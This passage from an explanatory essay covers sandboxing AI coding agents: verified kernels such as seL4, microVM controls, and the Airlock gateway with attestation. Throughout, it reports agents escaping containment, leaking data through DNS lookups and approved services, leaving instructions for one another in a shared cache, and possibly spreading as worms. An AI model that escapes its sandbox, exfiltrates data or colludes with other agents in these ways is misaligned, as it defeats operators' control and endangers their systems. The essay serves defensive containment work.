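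This design addresses several of the failures described earlier. The agent can't make internet name lookups, so it can't use them to send data out, as it could from Amazon's Code Interpreter. It also can't send its own packets into the host's networking code, which should block the route PwnEscape used. However, the direct link still relies on other kernel code.

The agent's changes return as a list of edits, and the signer checks each file before anything reaches the developer's copy. Files that can start other programs, such as an editor's task list, need explicit permission. This would have helped against the settings files in Pillar Security's audits if the list of files needing permission was complete.

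The controls contain about 25,600 lines of code, roughly half as many as Firecracker had in 2020. Random testing of the parts that handle untrusted data found nine problems, six of them in the proxy. The worst could have sent a request with a real credential to the wrong server while recording the right one. The developers fixed all nine. A network control can introduce flaws as well as remove them, but this code, unlike the Linux kernel, is small enough for a few people to read in full.

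*Tracekit Box* passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks on real hardware, but nobody has tested it with a capable agent trying to escape. It runs Firecracker without the jailer. It also controls which servers the agent contacts more tightly than what the agent sends them, so an approved server that fetches files from elsewhere could still pass data on, as Artifactory did at OpenAI.

### What an agent needs to do its job

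The smaller designs are easiest to use when the operator knows in advance what the program will do. A coding agent may need a compiler, a browser and packages that nobody chose beforehand, so its sandbox must support much of what an ordinary Linux computer does.

Of these layers, WebAssembly has the most trouble running existing software. A developer can compile a calculator or a file converter into a module fairly easily, but existing compilers, browsers and Python libraries with compiled parts are built for Linux. Agache and colleagues rejected language-based isolation for Lambda for the same reason. gVisor runs ordinary Linux programs, but in Anjali and colleagues' tests it supported only 237 of about 350 system calls, so a program that needed one of the others could fail.

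A microVM runs most Linux software because it contains a complete Linux kernel. Adding a compiler barely weakens the boundary, since the agent can already run any code. Additions weaken it mainly when they connect the microVM to something outside. A package installer needs a server to download from, a browser may need to reach many sites, and a graphics processor needs a driver with deep access to the hardware.

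*Tracekit Box* avoids some of these connections by not supporting graphics processors, remote logins or direct name lookups. Some browsers may fail because the proxy has to see which server they are contacting. It downloads only public container images and discards changes outside the project folder. Each restriction reduces what an agent can reach, but an operator who needs the missing feature may choose a more permissive sandbox or none at all, as several people in Prasakis's survey did.

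An operator can split a job across several sandboxes so that no single one needs every connection. The store's agent could install its library in a microVM that can reach only the package server, then run its tests in another with no network access. A small fixed program could upload the results, so the agent would never need access to the cloud storage. This works well for a predictable task, but an agent that finds it needs another library halfway through its tests would have to go back to the first microVM and start again.

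## Formally verified kernels and hardware-isolated gateways

Careful readers can miss errors even in code as short as *Tracekit Box*'s controls. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try, whereas a formal proof covers every case. Engineers describe mathematically what a mechanism must do and prove that its code does it, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step. No other method comes as close to meeting Anderson's 1972 requirement that people be able to analyse a security mechanism completely.

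According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), the first kernel that researchers verified directly was Kit, which had only about 300 lines of machine code for an imaginary computer. Its proof showed, among other things, that its tasks ran independently of one another. The best-known verified kernel is seL4. Its developers in Sydney finished the first version of its proof in 2009.

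### From a specification to machine code

seL4 is a microkernel, which does only the jobs that require full control of the machine. It controls which memory each program can use, switches between programs and passes messages between them. File systems, network code and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs.

The proof starts from a specification, a mathematical description of what each kernel operation does. For example, the specification of sending a message states what the receiver gets and what else in the machine changes. A second, more detailed description adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code comes below that. The developers then proved that each level refines the one above, which means that it can do only what the level above allows:

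behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(detailed design) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

If the specification never lets one program write to another's private memory, the C code can't either. AWS's Zelkova compares permission policies in a similar way, but automatically, whereas people had to write seL4's proof by hand and check it with a program called Isabelle.

The original proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes later proofs that remove this assumption by covering the machine code. A program converts the C code and the machine code into a common form, and solvers check that short stretches of the two are equivalent.

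These proofs rule out whole classes of flaws in the code they cover. ITScape, for instance, existed because KVM could keep using memory after releasing it. The verified part of seL4 can't have that flaw if the proof's assumptions hold.

### Two programs and one file

seL4 controls access with capabilities, tokens that each identify one object and state what the holder may do with it. They follow the same idea as the capabilities Hardy proposed after the billing-file accident. The kernel stores each program's tokens in numbered slots that the program can't edit.

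Suppose the online store's agent runs its tests in one program, and a second program uploads the results from one file that they share. seL4 manages memory, not files, so the file in this example is a region of memory.

| Program | Slot | Object | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runner | 1 | Results file | Read and write |
| Uploader | 1 | Results file | Read |
| Uploader | 2 | Network connection | Send |

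To use an object, a program gives the kernel the number of a slot that holds a token for that object. The uploader can't change the results, because its token for the file permits only reading. The test runner can't contact a server, because none of its slots holds a token for the network. Neither program can even refer to the store's price list. On Linux, by contrast, a program can request any file by name, and the kernel then has to check whether to allow it.

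Klein and colleagues also proved two security theorems about these tokens. The integrity theorem roughly states that a program can change only what its tokens authorise it to change, whatever requests it makes. The confidentiality theorem concerns what a program can learn. Imagine two copies of the machine that differ only in the price list, and write s ≈ t if the test runner can't tell state s from state t. Then, roughly,

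s ≈ t ⇒ step(s) ≈ step(t)

where step(s) is the state after the machine's next action. If the test runner can't tell the two copies apart at the start, it can't after one action, and therefore never can. This is a much stronger result than a failed attempt to steal the price list, because it covers every program that the agent could write.

The theorem also covers many of Lampson's less obvious leaks, such as one program signaling another by locking a file, as long as the mathematical model includes the mechanism they use. It does not rule out the test runner writing secrets into the results file for the uploader to send, because the operator's table permits that.

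### What the proof assumes

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that the original kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The formal proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and depended on several assumptions.

| Assumption | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The hardware works correctly | Processor flaws such as Spectre and Meltdown can reveal memory that the kernel protects |
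| The assembly code is correct | An error in those 600 lines could undermine the proof |
| The boot code is correct | About 1,200 lines could start the kernel in a bad state |
| The operator has handed out the right capabilities | The kernel faithfully enforces a mistaken permission |
| Timing does not matter | Programs can signal by slowing each other down, one of Lampson's covert channels |
| The kernel runs on one processor core | Proofs for several cores are only partly complete |

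The group has since relaxed some of these assumptions. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* lists extensions covering the software that sets up a system, Intel processors and Arm's features for running virtual machines. The single-core assumption is a serious limitation for a company that runs thousands of agents, because nearly all servers have many cores.

seL4's *Fact Sheet* reports that nobody has found a violation of a verified property since 2009. This is the project's own count, and an error in a driver or the boot code would not qualify. Far fewer people attack seL4 than Linux, too. But low counts were misleading for LibreSSL and crun because nothing else supported them, whereas seL4 has a proof that anyone can inspect and run through the checker again.

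A coding agent can't run directly on seL4, because its compilers and libraries need Linux. An operator could instead use seL4 as a hypervisor and put the agent in a Linux virtual machine. The code that simulates the machine's disk and network would run in ordinary programs outside the kernel. If the agent exploited a flaw in one of these programs, like those in libslirp, it would gain only that program's capabilities.

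In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, Klein proposes using this separation to gain assurance about systems of around a million lines of code. If the kernel keeps the components apart, engineers should need to verify only those that a particular security property depends on. But those can include complicated components. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* points out that the proof of seL4 does not extend to the complex parts outside the kernel, so it does not cover a driver that handles an agent's secrets.

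### Verified hypervisors and compilers

Researchers have also applied formal verification to other parts of a sandbox. In 2021, a team at Columbia University presented SeKVM, a modified version of the KVM hypervisor. The team moved control over virtual machines' memory into a core of a few thousand lines and proved that this core keeps each machine's data private and intact, even if an attacker controls the rest of KVM and Linux. This mainly protects virtual machines from the host, so an agent that broke into the unverified code could still use the host's network connection, though it couldn't read other virtual machines' memory.

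vWasm, from Carnegie Mellon University, is a compiler for WebAssembly. Its proof guarantees that the machine code it produces stays inside the module's own block of memory, which rules out translation errors like the one Wasmtime's developers fixed in 2023. The proof doesn't guarantee that the module will calculate the right answer. That is a sensible economy, because containment doesn't depend on it. The functions that the host gives the module are outside the proof.

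### Can AI write the proofs?

The main obstacle to verifying more software is the labor required. The original proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years, according to *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It had 200,000 lines, about 27 for every line of C it covered. As the kernel gained features and the developers proved more about it, the proof grew to around 500,000 lines by 2015 and is now 1.3 million. The developers accept no change to the code until the proof covers it.

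That is a rate of 375 verified lines per person per year. The Linux kernel in Anjali and colleagues' measurements had 806,318 lines, so verifying it would take about 2,150 person-years even if the effort grew only in proportion to size. Linux also changes every day, and its developers didn't write it to be formally verified.

Language models could reduce the cost of formal verification by writing the proofs. This is an unusually safe job to give them because the proof checker rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it. Developers still have to check that the model has proved the right statement and hasn't used a placeholder command to skip a step.

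Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on about 200,000 explained steps from seL4's existing proofs, leaving out those from the theorems they used for testing. The model had to write each proof in one go, without feedback from Isabelle. It proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different selection of 340 theorems, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The model also proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three cryptography projects.

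The result is promising for a seven-billion-parameter model, which is small enough for a company to run on its own computers. A frontier model might do much better. But the test was easier than verifying a new kernel, because people had already stated the theorems and supplied the definitions and intermediate results. seL4's proofs are also public, so the underlying model may have seen some of them before Zhang and colleagues trained it.

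*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that instead builds proofs one step at a time. A language model suggests each step, and a set of rules repairs mistakes in its form or meaning. One example is a theorem about what happens to the kernel's objects when a program swaps two capabilities. Kernel proofs contain thousands of such statements, and most are good targets for automation because they are tedious rather than deep.

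*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates the cost of proving seL4 correct with a frontier model. seL4's proof involves about 70,000 separate goals, or 140,000 counting older versions. At $12.60 each, the average cost of an existing proof-writing agent on standard tests, the total would be between $0.9 million and $1.8 million. The paper calls such costs prohibitive and proposes a cheaper method. But 20 person-years of specialist work at, say, $150,000 a year would cost $3 million, so the model would already be cheaper. The estimate leaves out the work of deciding which goals to prove and assumes that seL4's goals are no harder than the tests.

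If proofs took less work to produce, more of the risk would lie in the specification. *The Sandboxing Manifesto*, an essay by a sandbox vendor, argues that a sandbox changes the question from whether to trust the agent to whether to trust the specification. The second question is easier because reading a web page can change how an agent behaves, while a specification stays the same. But a specification can still be wrong. AWS's documentation of its own permission system missed two edge cases, so a proof based on it would have been valid but would have described a different system from the one AWS runs.

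### A second virtual machine as gatekeeper

Another weakness is that the software enforcing an agent's limits often runs on the same kernel as the agent, or on a host that the agent might take over. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), from Imperial College London and Microsoft, moved that software into its own virtual machine. They cite OpenAI's escaped agents as a reason for the design.

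Each agent gets two virtual machines. One holds the agent and its tools, and the other, the gateway, holds the rules, credentials and audit log. Both run in trusted execution environments, a processor feature that protects a virtual machine's memory even from the host's operating system. The gateway operates the agent machine's socket link and file system, and the agent's machine has no network card or disk that it can use independently.

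When the store's agent tries to download a library, the request goes over the socket link to the gateway. The gateway checks the destination and type of request against the operator's rules, makes the connection itself and passes back the data. As in *Tracekit Box*, the agent holds only placeholders for real credentials. The gateway also checks each file request that reaches it, including requests from the agent's own kernel, so an agent that became root in its machine would still be subject to the same rules.

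The gateway writes an audit log and copies it to an online ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. The gateway opens a new encrypted web connection only after the ledger has stored a record of it. It copies records of file access about every two seconds. If an agent did take over the gateway, it could falsify later records but not erase earlier ones, except for the last few seconds of records of file accesses, name lookups and unencrypted requests.

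To build this, Abdollahi and colleagues modified the firmware that manages protected virtual machines on Arm processors, the Linux kernels in both machines, QEMU, and OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents under a set of rules. They added about 12,600 lines of code. The modified firmware lets the two machines share memory and send each other signals that the host can't read or forge, and stops the agent's machine from sharing memory with anything else.

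### How a remote party can check the gateway

Attestation gives an outside service evidence that an agent is behind such a gateway, which the service cannot check directly. When a protected virtual machine starts, the firmware calculates a hash (a short fingerprint) of the machine's initial software and settings. The outside service sends a random number, and the firmware returns a signed statement containing the fingerprint and that number. The service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old statement.

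Airlock's statements also include the rule that the agent's machine can share memory only with the gateway. A booking website could then confirm that a request came from an agent confined under a known set of rules. Abdollahi and colleagues caution that attestation identifies which software started, but doesn't show that the software has no flaws, that nobody has taken it over since, or that the agent is honest.

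Attestation also depends on the security of the processor, which researchers have broken several times. In 2018 the Foreshadow attack used software alone to extract the keys that Intel's SGX processors used to sign attestations. In 2024 BadRAM defeated AMD's protection with a memory module that misreported its size. BadRAM requires someone to tamper with the module, so it is a small concern when the adversary is an agent. Software attacks are a more serious concern, and Dinaburg's agent has already attempted one.

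### What Airlock costs and what it leaves open

Airlock's measured overhead is modest. Abdollahi and colleagues ran an OpenClaw agent on 12 tasks, six times each. The average task took 85.7 seconds with all the software in one protected virtual machine and 91.4 seconds with Airlock, an increase of 7%. Local work took 33% longer, but the agent spent most of each task waiting for the language model. The audit log added another 4%.

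Some operations slowed down much more. The socket link carried 51% to 70% less data per second than a connection inside one machine, but it still carried at least 4.1 gigabits a second, more than the test board's network card could. Programs that force every small write to disk immediately lost 35% of their speed, which could matter for an agent that works with a database.

These figures are approximate because no processor with the necessary Arm features was on sale. The team used a simulated processor to check that the system worked, and measured its speed on a cheap board that imitated the protection in software. The evaluation measured performance and did not include an agent trying to break out. Airlock's security is supported by a reasoned argument, not a formal proof.

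The threat model assumes that the agent controls its own kernel and that the host is also hostile and may help the agent. It requires trust in the processor, the firmware and everything in the gateway. The gateway runs a complete Linux kernel, which by default processes the data arriving over the socket link. A flaw there could give the agent both the rules and the credentials. The trusted computing base is therefore much larger than the 12,600 new lines, although the agent can reach only a small part of it directly. Because the gateway runs a fixed set of programs, it is a much better candidate for a verified kernel than the agent's machine, which has to run whatever the agent installs.

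Trusted execution environments are also designed to protect a virtual machine from its host, while containing an agent requires protecting the host from the virtual machine. The agent's virtual machine still contacts QEMU on the host for some device settings. If an agent escaped by that route and the host had its own internet connection, the agent could bypass the gateway. Abdollahi and colleagues promise only that it would not have the user's credentials. That is still valuable, given how much the agents in July 2026 did with stolen tokens.

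Airlock does not try to prevent physical attacks, denial of service or misuse of services the operator has approved. Some timing channels also remain.

### Harm through a correct boundary

The exclusion of approved services matters because much of the harm so far has passed through permitted channels. This is the most serious objection to relying on any proof of isolation. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes sandboxing, which determines whether an agent can reach a resource, from the separate control needed to determine what the agent may do there. In its example, an agent's permissions restricted which part of a gym's booking system it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on.

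Operators are also giving agents more access. Anthropic reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to do a year earlier. It considers failures less likely than before but potentially more damaging.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (September 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green mentions a recent case at OpenAI in which an agent contacted a chatbot on another machine through internet name lookups, the same route that Amazon's Code Interpreter left open. OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model as a result.

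Green is more concerned about what agents can send each other. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green starts from the instructions that OpenAI's agents left for one another in the shared package cache. Companies now deploy personal agents that read email, chat messages and shared documents. Green argues that an agent that can be hijacked by a message and will pass it on has "the two halves of a worm", a program that spreads by itself. Even if every agent in the chain ran on a verified kernel, each kernel would correctly deliver the message. Green notes that nobody has yet seen such a worm outside a test.

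Defenders of verification can reply that a small, proven base leaves few enough channels to examine. With Linux, a reviewer checking how data could leave a container must consider about 300 system calls and all the code behind them. With seL4, the reviewer can start from a list of the agent's capabilities, and with Airlock, from two devices. The shorter list is an advantage because a reviewer is unlikely to overlook a network library like libslirp when it is one of only two entries.

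But a short list of channels contains an agent only if each channel is also narrow. Artifactory alone was enough for OpenAI's agents, because it had so many functions. Suppose the store's gateway accepts nothing from the agent except "pass" or "fail" for each of 200 tests. Each upload can then carry at most 200 bits, or 25 bytes, so an agent would need two uploads to leak a 256-bit encryption key. If the gateway instead accepts a free-form log of one megabyte, a single upload could hold about 31,000 such keys.

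Because the narrow format is simple and takes little code to check, engineers could prove that a gateway enforces it. They still couldn't prove that the agent reports its test results truthfully, or that the cloud storage company protects them. The format would also inconvenience the developer, who couldn't tell from a list of passes and failures why the checkout page is still broken.
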